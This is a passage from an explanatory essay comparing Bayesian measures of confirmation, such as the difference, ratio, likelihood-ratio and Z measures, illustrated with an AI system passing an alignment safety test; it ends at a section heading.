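In their example, the evidence has a probability of about 42% if X is true and 38% if X is false. For Y, the figures are 40% and 39%. The evidence is more probable if X is true than if Y is true, and less probable if X is false than if Y is false, so by the weak law it should confirm X more. It raises the probability of X from 31% to 33.3% and that of Y from 10% to 10.26%. The improbability of X therefore falls by 0.23, from 3.23 to 3, and that of Y falls by 0.25, from 10 to 9.75, so the evidence confirms Y more on the new measure. Festa and Cevolani show that the difference between posterior and prior odds can violate the weak law too.

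Festa and Cevolani argue against rejecting a measure because it has this property. They say that intuitions have been a poor guide in this field, and that there is also a respectable intuition in favor of the property. When two hypotheses predict a success equally well, someone in Popper's tradition may want to give more credit to the bolder, less probable one. No measure can do that and also satisfy the weak laws of likelihood.

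This is a reason to stop treating the law as part of what "confirmation" means, but only a weak reason to stop using it. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi knew of no incremental measure that violates it and has a serious historical defense. Festa and Cevolani's two counterexamples, the normalized difference and the odds difference, both rise with the posterior when the hypothesis and its prior are fixed, so they rank evidence for that hypothesis exactly as d, r, l, Z and F do.

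### Two requirements that no measure can meet

Every argument Fitelson examined works with d, so d could still have been the right measure. Brössel ruled this out in 2013 by adding more measures and two more arguments. He tested nine measures against six requirements, each of which at least one argument in the literature depends on.

| Requirement | Measures that meet it | Measures that do not |
|---|---|---|
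| Adding an irrelevant claim weakens confirmation (two versions) | d, l, F, Z, s, n, c | r, m |
| Adding an irrelevant claim weakens disconfirmation | d, l, F, s, n, c | r, m, Z |
| A higher posterior for the same hypothesis means more confirmation | d, r, l, F, Z | s, n, m, c |
| Logicality | l, F, Z | d, r, s, n, m, c |
| Continuity | d, r, s, n, m, c | l, F, Z |

No measure meets all six. The closest are d, l and F, which meet five each.

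Logicality is a requirement on confirmation measures from a 2006 paper by Fitelson. If confirmation theory extends deductive logic, no inductive argument should be stronger than a deductively valid one. Evidence that entails a hypothesis must therefore give it the maximum score, and evidence that refutes it must give it the minimum.

Continuity comes from Franz Huber, who argued in 2005 that the point of confirmation is to lead people to the most informative of the true theories. A hypothesis is more informative the more possibilities it rules out, so Huber measured its informativeness as 1 minus its prior. Continuity says that the more informative of two hypotheses must get the higher score if its posterior is higher, equal or only slightly lower. The shortfall allowed can depend on the size of the gap in informativeness.

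Brössel proved that no possible measure can satisfy both Logicality and Continuity. Suppose you learn that a card is the ace of hearts. This entails that it is a heart and that it is red, so by Logicality both hypotheses get the maximum score. But "it is a heart" had a prior of 25% and "it is red" had a prior of 50%, so the heart hypothesis was more informative. Since both posteriors are now 100%, the heart hypothesis must get the higher score by Continuity, which contradicts Logicality.

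On Z both hypotheses score 1, and on l both scores are infinite. On d they score 0.75 and 0.5.

The conflict also affects hypotheses that are close to certain. Suppose evidence raises X from 20% to 99.9% and Y from 50% to 99.99%. X is much more informative, and its posterior is less than a tenth of a percentage point lower. X scores higher on d, by 0.80 to 0.50, and on r, by 5 to 2. But Y scores higher on the likelihood ratio, by about 10,000 to 4,000, and also on Z. This reversal can occur however small a difference between posteriors someone chooses to ignore, provided the posteriors are close enough to 100%.

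The proof is sound, but it relies on a strong reading of "maximum". Logicality sets one top score for all hypotheses. A weaker requirement is that entailing evidence give each hypothesis the highest score that hypothesis can get. On d the highest possible score is 1 − p, so entailing evidence gives the hypothesis that a card is a heart its limit of 0.75, and the hypothesis that it is red its limit of 0.5. The weaker requirement follows from the rule that confirmation rises with the posterior, because no posterior is higher than 100%. It is compatible with Continuity, since d and r meet both. The disagreement is over whether proofs of two different hypotheses must count as equally strong support. Kuipers, for one, thought that the most support a hypothesis can get should depend on the hypothesis.

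### Two ways to repair an argument

Fitelson offered two remedies for a measure-sensitive argument. One is to rebuild it so that it is valid on every measure with a serious defense. The other is to state the choice of measure as a premise and defend it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later discussion of Bayesian confirmation sets r aside as inadequate and considers only results that hold for d, l and Z, and for any measure ordinally equivalent to one of them. It warns that these results do not always hold for r.

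An argument that works on more measures usually has a weaker conclusion. Rosenkrantz calculated exactly how much support a hypothesis loses when a claim is added to it, but his argument fails on l. Earman's argument works on l, though he concluded only that some support is lost. Neither argument works on r, which gives the hypothesis the same score with or without the added claim, so weakening the conclusion about how much support is lost doesn't help. Anyone who wants to argue that the added claim reduces support must explain why r is wrong.

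The second course has a drawback too, because Brössel's proof forces anyone who chooses d to give up Logicality and anyone who chooses l to give up Continuity. They must then explain why the argument that needed the lost requirement was not worth keeping. Brössel finds it "very attractive" to accept more than one measure instead, but that requires saying which measure suits which purpose, and which measures suit none.

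## Is there good reason to prefer one measure?

Brössel notes that most Bayesians who write about confirmation lean towards monism, the view that only one measure is adequate, apart from changes of scale. Monists usually list conditions that a good measure should meet, then prove that only their own measure meets them all. Few people dispute the proofs, so the disagreement is about the conditions, and one that sounds harmless can determine which measure qualifies.

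### One premise separates r from l

Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, proposed five conditions. In words, they are:

1. The score is positive when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, negative when it lowers that probability and zero when it does neither.
2. The score depends only on probabilities involving the hypothesis and the evidence.
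3. The score never falls when the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable and the overall probability of the evidence stays the same. It never rises when the evidence becomes more probable overall and its probability given the hypothesis stays the same.
4. The scores for successive pieces of evidence combine in a regular way, and if two pieces cancel out, their scores add up to zero.
5. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence confirms them equally.

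Only the logarithm of r meets all five conditions. But *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (Huber, 2008) shows that a slight change makes the same proof lead to l. Milne compares a, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, with the overall probability of the evidence, while Huber compares a with b, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Both r and l meet the first four conditions in either version, so only the fifth distinguishes between them. Huber's fifth condition requires two cases to get the same score if they have the same a and the same b, and l is the only measure that meets this along with the other four.

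This is why r and l gave different results for the green and grue emeralds. Both hypotheses entail the evidence, so by Milne's fifth condition the evidence supports them equally. But the evidence was about 1% likely if the green hypothesis was false and 10% likely if the grue hypothesis was false, and l depends on these probabilities.

Milne defends the fifth condition as a weak consequence of the likelihood principle. On this principle, comparing how evidence bears on two hypotheses requires only the probability of the evidence under each. But someone can use the principle to decide which of two rivals the evidence favors without accepting that it also fixes how much the evidence confirms each. Sober, for example, states a law of likelihood that leaves out prior probabilities and doesn't imply Milne's condition.

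Fitelson raised a different objection, that Milne's proof needs strong and unmotivated continuity assumptions. These assumptions seem to exclude simple cases, such as drawing balls from an urn of known composition. Huber replied that a measure has to work for every way of assigning probabilities, and there are infinitely many ways even for one urn.

Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2012), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, made this dispute unnecessary by finding proofs that don't assume continuity. They start with two axioms that r and l share. The score depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and the two together, and for a fixed hypothesis it is higher exactly when the posterior is higher. A third axiom then settles the choice:

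- If the third axiom is the law of likelihood, the measure must be r or ordinally equivalent to it. By this law, evidence confirms one hypothesis more than another exactly when the first makes the evidence more probable.
- If the third axiom is modularity, the measure must be l or ordinally equivalent to it.

Modularity is about evidence from independent sources. Suppose that passing one test makes no difference to the chance of passing another among aligned systems, and likewise among misaligned systems. Modularity then requires that a pass on the second test give the same support whether or not the system has already passed the first.

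Suppose the systems in the earlier example take a second, independent test with the same pass rates of 90% and 20%. The first pass raises the probability of alignment from 30% to 66%, and the second raises it to 90%.

| Measure | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| r | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The second pass is weaker evidence than the first on d and r, but stronger on Z. The two passes are equal only on the likelihood ratio, l. Someone who thinks of support as a property of the test result will find this a strong point for l, because the two tests are equally good at telling aligned systems from misaligned ones. It won't persuade someone who thinks of support as how far the probability moved, because the second pass moved it fewer percentage points.

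### Evidence as a weight

The likelihood ratio was useful in practice before most philosophers took it up. According to Good, Alan Turing used it in codebreaking during the Second World War and called it the factor in favor of a hypothesis. Doctors now use it to summarize how informative a diagnostic test is, and forensic scientists use it to express the value of evidence in court.

Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence", a fitting name because the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. Each pass in the example has a weight of 1.5 in natural logarithms, so their combined weight is 3.0. On l, independent tests contribute the same amounts in either order. Scores on d and on the logarithm of r also add up, but when two tests differ, each test's contribution depends on which result came first.

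Good published a formal derivation in 1960. A simpler version of the case needs only two premises:

1. The weight of a piece of evidence depends only on a and b.
2. For a fixed hypothesis and prior, evidence that leads to a higher posterior weighs more.

At a prior of 50%, the posterior is a / (a + b), which rises exactly when the likelihood ratio a/b rises. The weight must therefore rise with a/b at that prior, by the second premise. Since the first premise implies that the weight is the same at every other prior, it always rises with the likelihood ratio.

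Almost everyone who favors d, r or Z accepts the second premise, so they must reject the first. They can object that the first premise assumes what Good needed to show, because a measure that depends only on a and b ignores the prior by design. Good's defenders can reply that an expert witness has to report what the evidence contributes without knowing what the jurors believed beforehand. That is a good reason for expert witnesses to use l, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks how strong the evidence is wants the same information.

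### An airliner and a glider

In 2009, José Zalabardo tried to support l with judgments about particular cases. He began with an example from George Schlesinger. Engineers think that a type of airliner has a one in a billion chance of crashing on a flight, until an inspection reveals a flaw that raises the chance to 1 in 100. For soldiers who land gliders behind enemy lines, unusual weather raises the chance of dying from 26% to 27%. Schlesinger and Zalabardo judge that the inspection supports the hypothesis of a crash much more than the weather supports the hypothesis of a death.

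| Measure | Airliner | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.00999... | 0.01 |
| Z | 0.00999... | 0.0135 |
| r | 10 million | 1.04 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10.1 million | 1.05 |

This counts against d and Z, which score the glider slightly higher. Zalabardo then excluded s and n with the rule that a higher posterior for the same hypothesis means more support. To exclude r, he required that when two cases have the same a, the evidence gives more support in the case with the lower b, even if the hypotheses differ.

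Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, accept the conclusion but find a tension between this last requirement and the airliner example. They compare two hypotheses, each with an a of 95%. The evidence for the first has a b of 2.5% and raises its probability from 67% to 99%. The evidence for the second has a b of 3.3% and raises its probability from 10% to 76%. By Zalabardo's requirement, the first hypothesis has stronger support, and its likelihood ratio is also higher, at 38 against 28.5. But the airliner example seemed to show that a large relative increase in probability means strong support, and by that standard the second should have much stronger support, since its r is 7.6 against 1.5 for the first.

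They suggest that a hypothesis that ends up almost certain may deserve a high score even if it started out probable. This makes sense if confirmation is a weaker form of proof, but they don't insist on that view. They replace Zalabardo's requirement with a narrower one that compares how strongly one piece of evidence supports two hypotheses. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, it must give more support to the one whose falsehood would make the evidence less probable.

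This narrower requirement excludes r, but it contradicts Milne's fifth condition, which requires the evidence to support two such hypotheses equally. Whenever the evidence confirms both hypotheses, the narrower requirement favors the one that was initially more probable, as with green and grue. Anyone who accepts Milne's condition will therefore reject the narrower requirement, and the argument gives them no separate reason to change their minds.

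Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* also identifies a small error. If the evidence is impossible on both hypotheses, both likelihood ratios are zero whatever b is, so even l violates the new requirement. Limiting the requirement to evidence that is possible on both hypotheses fixes this.

Roche's main objection is about what "increase in probability" means. The phrase must refer to a distance between the posterior and either the prior or the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence is false. That distance could be the difference between the two probabilities, or the difference as a share of the largest possible increase. This gives four readings, and Roche argues that l is wrong on all of them.

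For example, suppose one piece of evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 100%, and another raises the probability of a different hypothesis from 99% to 100%. The first increase is much larger in percentage points, but the likelihood ratio is infinite for both. In another of Roche's examples, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 1% to 99% and that of another from about 0.00004% to 1%. The first increase is nearly all of the increase that was possible and the second is about 1% of it, yet the likelihood ratio is about 9,800 for the first and 23,600 for the second.

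These examples show that l doesn't measure distance in percentage points or as a share of the points available, but they don't show that points are the right unit. Someone who measures distance in odds will say that going from odds of 1 in 2.3 million to odds of 1 in 99 covers the greater distance. Roche allows that l could be adequate on a fifth reading or in a different sense of confirmation. So l is the natural measure for people who think in odds and a poor one for people who think in points. The airliner example alone can't settle which way of thinking is better, because r works just as well for that example.

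### Comparing the sizes of gaps

All these arguments are about which evidence is stronger, but people also want to say whether it is a little stronger or much stronger. That requires a scale like degrees Celsius, on which the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. In *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, Vassend (2014) argues that l is the only measure that could provide such a scale.

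The argument starts from the fact that people's probabilities are never exact. Someone who looks at the sky and puts the chance of rain at 75% has no grounds for calling 74% or 76% irrational. Even careful estimates from data are rough. If a coin lands heads four times in ten tosses, 40% is the best estimate of its bias, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 70%. Vassend's premises are:

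1. The score depends only on the prior and the posterior.
2. We can interpret the gap between two scores only if a small slip in a probability changes the score by the same amount wherever on the scale the slip occurs.
3. The size of a small slip in a probability x is proportional to x(1 − x).

The first premise excludes s, n, m and c. Vassend defends the premise with David Atkinson's point that adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence makes the evidence less probable but shouldn't change how much it supports the hypothesis.

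The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A slip of five percentage points is small for a probability of 50% but enormous for one of 0.001%, so the size of a small slip must depend on the probability, x. It can't be proportional to x, because a slip in the probability of H is also a slip in the probability of not-H. If H has a probability of 99%, not-H has a probability of 1%, and the same slip has to count as small for both. Making the size proportional to x(1 − x) treats H and not-H alike. A slip that is 2.5 points at 50% is then about 0.1 points at both 1% and 99%.

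Vassend derives l from these premises and the convention that neutral evidence scores zero. The same reasoning leads to d if the errors have a fixed size, and to the logarithm of r if they are proportional to x. Each of the three measures therefore corresponds to a different view about which errors in a probability are equally serious.

The condition needs a small correction, because even l doesn't meet it exactly. A slip of 0.1 × x(1 − x) raises the logarithm of the odds by 0.095 at 1%, 0.100 at 50% and 0.105 at 99%. The changes become equal only as the slips become very small, which is all the proof requires.

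A more serious difficulty is that x(1 − x) isn't the only reasonable choice. Vassend also defends it on statistical grounds, as the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. But the width of the confidence interval for the coin depends on the square root of that variance. Slips proportional to the square root also treat H and not-H alike, and they lead to a different measure, based on the arcsine of the square root of each probability. Vassend can reply that such slips could push a probability close to 100% past 100%, which slips proportional to x(1 − x) never do. This reply supports x(1 − x), though less strongly than the proof appears to.

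Vassend concludes only that if any measure makes gaps meaningful, l does. The argument leaves open that no measure does, in which case phrases like "much stronger evidence" would have no exact meaning.

### Confirmation as an extension of logic

The main argument for Z starts from Carnap's idea that inductive logic extends deductive logic. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez turn this idea into two principles. The first, which is close to Logicality, requires proof to score higher than any evidence short of proof, and refutation to score lower than any evidence short of refutation.

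Someone rolls a die and tells you that it landed on two. This proves that it didn't land on one, which was already 83% likely, so d is 0.17. If you learn instead that it landed on one or two, the probability of a one rises from 17% to 50%, and d is 0.33. So d is higher for the inconclusive evidence than for the proof. Z is higher for the proof, at 1 compared with 0.4, and so is the likelihood ratio, at infinity compared with 5. The three measures that satisfy this principle, Z, l and F, are the same three that meet Logicality.

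The other principle is that swapping or negating the evidence and the hypothesis must preserve the strength of support exactly when it preserves proof or refutation in deductive logic. For example, if E refutes H then H refutes E, so disconfirmation must be equally strong in both directions. Only Z meets all the requirements that follow from this principle.

Glass and McCartney reply that l already matches logic in the extreme cases of proof and refutation, which may be all that an extension of logic requires. Logic has no degrees, so it doesn't determine how degrees of confirmation should behave between the extremes. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez answer with examples of nearly conclusive evidence, in which they find the same patterns intuitive. Their examples make the second principle attractive, but someone who doesn't share these intuitions can still accept the idea of extending logic and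 choose l.

Z also treats confirming and disconfirming evidence differently in a way that is hard to justify. Suppose some evidence has an overall probability of 40%, and two hypotheses each give it a probability of 10%. Z is then −0.75 for both hypotheses, whatever their priors. If both instead give the evidence the same probability above 40%, Z is higher for the hypothesis with the higher prior. Glass and McCartney call this strange, since nothing about confirmation suggests that the prior should matter for equally good predictions but not for equally bad ones. Fitelson, who also wants confirmation theory to extend logic, rejects Z too, and calls its problem serious in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021).

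Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez also tested how well the measures predict people's judgments, using data from an experiment with 26 participants. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each participant, the experimenters secretly picked one of the urns at random and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how much that draw affected the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that the urn was B. The table gives the average correlation between these judgments and each measure.

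| Predictor | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| F | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| n | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| m | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| r | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| s | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| c | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| d | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior was the worst predictor, which suggests that the participants could distinguish the impact of a draw from the final probability. Z was the best, but only slightly better than F. It predicted better than F for 18 of the 26 people on each hypothesis, and the difference between the two measures' average correlations was not statistically significant for urn A and only borderline for urn B.

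The design also made it hard to separate Z from F. They are equal whenever the prior is 50%, as it was for everyone's first draw, so they could differ only on later draws. The much larger gap between these two and d is more informative, although it comes from one kind of task and a small group.

A good fit with people's judgments shows what they probably mean when they call evidence strong, which matters to anyone who has to choose words for a public report. But people's judgments about probability are often mistaken, so a good fit doesn't show that they are right to judge strength this way. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez treat the formal case for Z and its descriptive accuracy as separate questions, and they ask for more research on whether the result holds outside the urn task.

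### Evidence that is already known

Christensen and Joyce defend s because it handles old evidence better than other measures. Scientists often say that a theory is supported by a fact that everyone has known for years. But once people are almost certain of a fact, they have already taken it into account, so becoming fully certain of it can hardly change the probability of the theory.

In the first test, the prior probability of alignment was 30% and the chance of a pass was 41%. Suppose someone hears from a reliable source that the system passed, and becomes 99% sure of it. Their probability of alignment is now 65%, and full certainty about the pass would raise it to only 66%. With these new probabilities, d falls from 0.36 to 0.006 and the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 1.03, as if the pass were almost worthless as evidence. But s stays at 0.61, because it is the probability of alignment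 given a pass minus the probability given a failure, and the report doesn't change either of those probabilities.

This is a real advantage, but only while the person is less than 100% sure of the pass. At 100%, the probability of alignment given a failure has no ordinary definition, and neither does s. Defenders of the other measures can also reply that the right probabilities are those from before the news arrived. These are easy to identify for a safety test with a known date, but may be hard to identify for a fact that a scientist learned as a child.

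In *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, Climenhaga (2012) objects that s depends on how the evidence is worded. In the paper's example, a detective is chasing a murderer who had a 50% chance of fleeing through a forest. The murderer is clumsy, so if he went that way, there is a 70% chance that he dropped the weapon there. If he went another way, there is only a 0.1% chance that the weapon is in the forest. The detective finds it in sector 12, one of the forest's 100 equal sectors, and radios the police chief.

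The detective could say either "the weapon is in the forest" or "the weapon is in sector 12". Both reports raise the probability that the murderer fled through the forest to 99.86%, with a likelihood ratio of 700. But s is 0.77 for the first report and only 0.50 for the second. This is because learning that the weapon is *not* in the forest would have lowered the probability to 23%, whereas learning that it is not in sector 12 would have left it at almost 50%. On s, the more precise report is therefore weaker evidence, even though the extra detail has nothing to do with whether the murderer fled through the forest. The measures n, m and c have the same problem.

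A defender of s could say that evidence helps by removing the worry that it might have turned out false, and that the detective had little reason to worry about sector 12 in particular. Climenhaga answers that the sector 12 report also removes the larger worry, because a weapon in sector 12 is in the forest. He also shows that limiting s to reports that don't entail each other doesn't help. "The weapon is in one of sectors 1 to 10" and "the weapon is in sector 12" can't both be true, and s still ranks the first higher for no good reason.

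The objection is convincing against s as a measure of what a result shows. A developer could lower its own evidence's score on s by adding an irrelevant detail about the wording of one answer to "the system passed". But s can still help someone choose what to find out, as with the stricter test earlier. Before the search, it would be far more useful to learn whether the weapon is anywhere in the forest than whether it is in sector 12.

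### More than one measure

If s and l measure different things, it may be a mistake to look for a single best measure. Joyce takes this view of d and s, writing that "there is no choice to be made here", because they serve somewhat different purposes. He says the same of r and l. As Huber explains, Joyce thinks a hypothesis's probability measures the total evidence for it and its odds measure the net evidence, so r compares the total evidence before and after new data, while l compares the net evidence.

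Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He held in 1950 that nobody can strictly call an explication right or wrong, because the everyday concept is too vague to settle the question. It can only be satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. This leaves room for an explication to be more satisfactory than its rival for one purpose and less so for another.

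Huber draws a similar lesson from the two versions of Milne's proof. They describe which factors r and l depend on, but can't establish which factors people should consider. He thinks philosophers should settle that by asking which goals a measure serves.

Pluralism can become an excuse for picking whichever measure suits an argument, so Brössel's demand that pluralists say which measures they need and why is important. At least some of the measures have a clear use when an AI system passes a safety test.

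Suppose that releasing a misaligned system would cost $100 million and releasing an aligned one would bring in $100 million. A pass on the test from the earlier example lowers the expected cost of a release from $70 million to $34 million. The fall of $36 million is d times the $100 million cost, and the percentage fall, 51%, is Z. The same pass raises the expected benefit from $30 million to $66 million, a factor of 2.2, which is r. A decision-maker might want to know any of these quantities, and each measure gives one of them correctly.

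But these three answers all depend on the decision-maker's prior, so they describe the effect of the pass on one person's probabilities. An evaluator writing for many readers can't use any of them without choosing a prior for those readers. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because each reader can combine it with their own prior.

### What it costs to reject l

The axioms of Crupi, Chater and Tentori show exactly what someone who prefers another measure has to deny. All nine measures satisfy the axiom that confirmation depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and the two together, so they differ in which of the other three axioms they satisfy.

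| Measure | A higher posterior for the same hypothesis means more support | Law of likelihood | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l, F | Yes | No | Yes |
| r | Yes | Yes | No |
| d, Z | Yes | No | No |
| n | No | No | Yes |
| m | No | Yes | No |
| s, c | No | No | No |

Someone who prefers s, n, m or c has to deny that a higher posterior for the same hypothesis always means more support. The detective's two reports show how hard that is to accept, because these measures also give different scores to evidence that leads to the same posterior.

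Someone who prefers d, r or Z has to deny modularity and accept that a pass on an independent test can give more or less support depending on which other tests the system has already passed. This is reasonable if "support" means the change in somebody's probability, but much less so if it means what the test result itself contributes. Disputes over published evaluations are usually about what the result itself contributes.

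For that purpose, l has the best case of the nine measures, and that case doesn't rest on intuitions about airliners. But anyone who adopts l has to give up the form of the law of likelihood that leads to r, and accept that extremely strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis with a probability of 1%.

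## How does the strength of a pass depend on what one believed before?

Most of the measures other than the likelihood ratio depend on the reader's prior, so two people with different priors can give the same pass different scores even if they accept every detail of the test report. The formulas determine how much the scores differ.

### The measures in terms of the prior and the two pass rates

The overall probability of a pass is an average of the two pass rates, weighted by the prior:

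P(E) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is p × a / P(E). Dividing the posterior by p gives r, which is a / P(E). Subtracting p from the posterior gives d, which is p × (a − P(E)) / P(E). Since a − P(E) equals (1 − p) × (a − b), d is also p × (1 − p) × (a − b) / P(E). Dividing d by 1 − p gives Z, and dividing d by the probability of a failure, 1 − P(E), gives s.

| Measure | Formula when a is greater than b | As the prior goes from 0 to 1 |
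|---|---|---|
| r | a / P(E) | Falls from a/b to 1 |
| d | p(1 − p)(a − b) / P(E) | Rises from 0, then falls back to 0 |
| Z | p(a − b) / P(E) | Rises from 0 to 1 − b/a |
| Likelihood ratio | a / b | Stays the same |
| F | (a − b) / (a + b) | Stays the same |
| s | p(1 − p)(a − b) / [P(E) × (1 − P(E))] | Rises from 0 to 1 if a = 1; otherwise rises, then falls back to 0 |
| n | a − b | Stays the same |
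| m | (1 − p)(a − b) | Falls from a − b to 0 |
| c | p(1 − p)(a − b) | Rises from 0 to its peak at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0 |

Only the likelihood ratio, F and n have no p in their formulas.

### One test, five readers

Suppose five people read a report on a test that aligned systems always pass and misaligned systems pass 10% of the time. All five accept both figures, so a is 1 and b is 0.1. They differ only in how probable they thought alignment was before the test.

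| Prior | Posterior | r | d | Z | s | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 24% | 76% | 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 10 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 10 |

Measured by r, the pass is strongest for the skeptic, whose prior is 1%, and has almost no strength for the optimist, whose prior is 99%. Z reverses this order. Measured by d, the pass is strongest for the reader with a 24% prior and weak for both the skeptic and the optimist.

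The orders are opposite because r depends only on the change in the probability of alignment, and Z only on the change in the probability of misalignment. The pass multiplies the skeptic's probability of alignment by 9.2 but lowers the skeptic's probability of misalignment only from 99% to 91%, a factor of 1.09. It can hardly raise the optimist's probability of alignment, but it lowers the optimist's probability of misalignment from 1% to 0.1%, a factor of 9.9.

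Since a is 1 here, r is also 1 divided by the probability of a pass, so it measures how surprising the pass was. The skeptic gave the system an 11% chance of passing, and the optimist gave it 99%.

The peak of d has a simple explanation. A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies everyone's odds by 10, and this covers the most percentage points when the prior and the posterior are equally far from 50%. Here they are 24% and 76%. In general the peak is at a prior of

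p = 1 / (1 + √(a/b))

With a likelihood ratio of 100, d would peak for a reader with a prior of 9%, and a pass would raise that reader's probability to 91%. So as the test gets better, d peaks for a more skeptical reader.

Two of these readers could agree about the test and still disagree about whether the pass was strong evidence. The skeptic could call it strong because alignment is now nine times as probable, and the optimist could call it weak because it added less than one percentage point. *Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen, 1999) compares questions about evidence with questions about campaign money. Someone who asks how much support a candidate gets from an interest group might want to know the number of dollars, the group's share of the candidate's funds, or how badly the candidate would miss the money. The answers can differ, since a group can give a large sum that the candidate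 doesn't need. Christensen suspects that "how much does this evidence support the hypothesis?" is just as unclear.

A reader may also be an optimist only because the system has already passed other tests. This is why the second of two equally good tests scored lower than the first on d and r. In an example from Christensen, a man who wonders whether deer live in a wood finds deer droppings and becomes almost certain that they do. He then finds a shed antler, which can hardly make him more certain. Christensen judges that the droppings and the antler now support his belief equally well, and that it would be odd if the support depended on which he found first. This judgment is a reason to want modularity, which d and r lack.

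### Why s is almost 1 for the optimist

The optimist's probability rose by less than one percentage point, yet s is 0.999, almost the highest possible score. This is because aligned systems never fail the test, so the probability of alignment after a failure is zero and s equals the posterior after a pass.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), James Joyce calls the quantity behind s the effective increment of evidence. This increment was large for the optimist because a failure, which had a 0.9% chance of happening, would have taken the probability of alignment from 99% to zero. Nearly all of the optimist's score comes from this hypothetical drop.

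The score s is also sensitive to small changes in how often aligned systems pass. If they pass 99% of the time instead of always, the likelihood ratio falls only from 10 to 9.9, but the optimist's s falls from 0.999 to 0.48. The optimist thinks misaligned systems are so rare that about half of all failures would now come from aligned ones, so a failure would leave the probability of alignment at 52% instead of zero. A high s for a reader with a high prior therefore depends on a very precise estimate of how often aligned systems fail.

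### Does r ignore the prior?

The column for r may surprise readers of the philosophical literature, which often presents r as ignoring the prior. Joyce asks whether evidence supports a more probable hypothesis more than a less probable one when both predict the evidence equally well, and replies that "the difference measures answer yes, the ratio measures answer no". Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza argue in *Medidas de apoyo evidencial* that support should not depend on the prior, so they favor the logarithm of r. But Joyce also quotes the biostatistician Richard Royall, who rejects r because it does depend on the prior, which is "generally unknown and/or personal".

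These writers hold different things fixed. Since r = a / P(E), changing the prior doesn't change r if a and P(E) are fixed. If a and b are fixed instead, changing the prior changes P(E) and therefore r.

When we compare two hypotheses using the same piece of evidence, P(E) is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* describes a patient who arrives at an emergency room with a headache, muscle aches and fatigue. Among patients with these symptoms, 3% have Lyme disease, 27% have influenza and about 22% have a fever, including 90% of those with Lyme disease and 70% of those with influenza.

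| | Before the fever is known | After | r | d | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease | 3% | 13% | 4.2 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| Influenza | 27% | 89% | 3.3 | 0.62 | 21 |

Here r depends only on how often each disease comes with a fever, so it is higher for Lyme disease even though that disease is much rarer. The other two measures are higher for influenza.

Kuipers called this advantage for the more probable hypothesis a Matthew effect, after the Gospel of Matthew's "unto every one that hath shall be given". He applied the idea to hypotheses that entail the evidence, and Festa extended it to other cases. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche 2014) corrects Festa's list of the measures that have the effect. For confirming evidence, d, l and Z have it, but r does not. However, the definition assumes that a / P(E) stays fixed while the prior changes.

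People who read the same safety report usually share a and b instead, and disagree about P(E) because they disagree about the prior, so the Matthew results don't apply to them. As the prior rises, Z still rises, but l stays the same, r falls, and d rises and then falls. Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza want the strength of a passed test not to depend on the reader's prior. Anyone who shares that aim has a reason to use l rather than r.

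### What readers must still agree on

Readers will get the same likelihood ratio only if they agree about b, the probability that a misaligned system passes, and b also depends on what they believe. Suppose the test catches every misaligned system of one kind and none of a second kind, and aligned systems always pass. A reader who thinks one in ten misaligned systems is of the second kind will set b at 0.1 and get a likelihood ratio of 10. A reader who thinks half of them are will set b at 0.5 and get a ratio of 2. These readers could still have the same prior for alignment and agree about what the test can catch.

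Statisticians meet the same difficulty whenever a hypothesis covers many possibilities. They use the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Each probability is averaged over the possibilities its hypothesis covers. For a passed test, the Bayes factor is a/b. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, note that the averaging requires a probability for each possibility within a hypothesis. They see an advantage in this, because it lets people include what else they know, and a drawback, because the probabilities are hard to set when people know little.

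Royall's case against r has a similar limit. He wants scientific reports to use only the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis, because these are better known and more objective than priors. Joyce replies that fairly few hypotheses imply a definite probability for the evidence. "The system is misaligned" doesn't imply one. Using l removes the disagreement about how likely misalignment is, but not about which kinds are likely. An evaluator who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore also say what mixture of misaligned systems it assumes.

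### Two test suites, one reader

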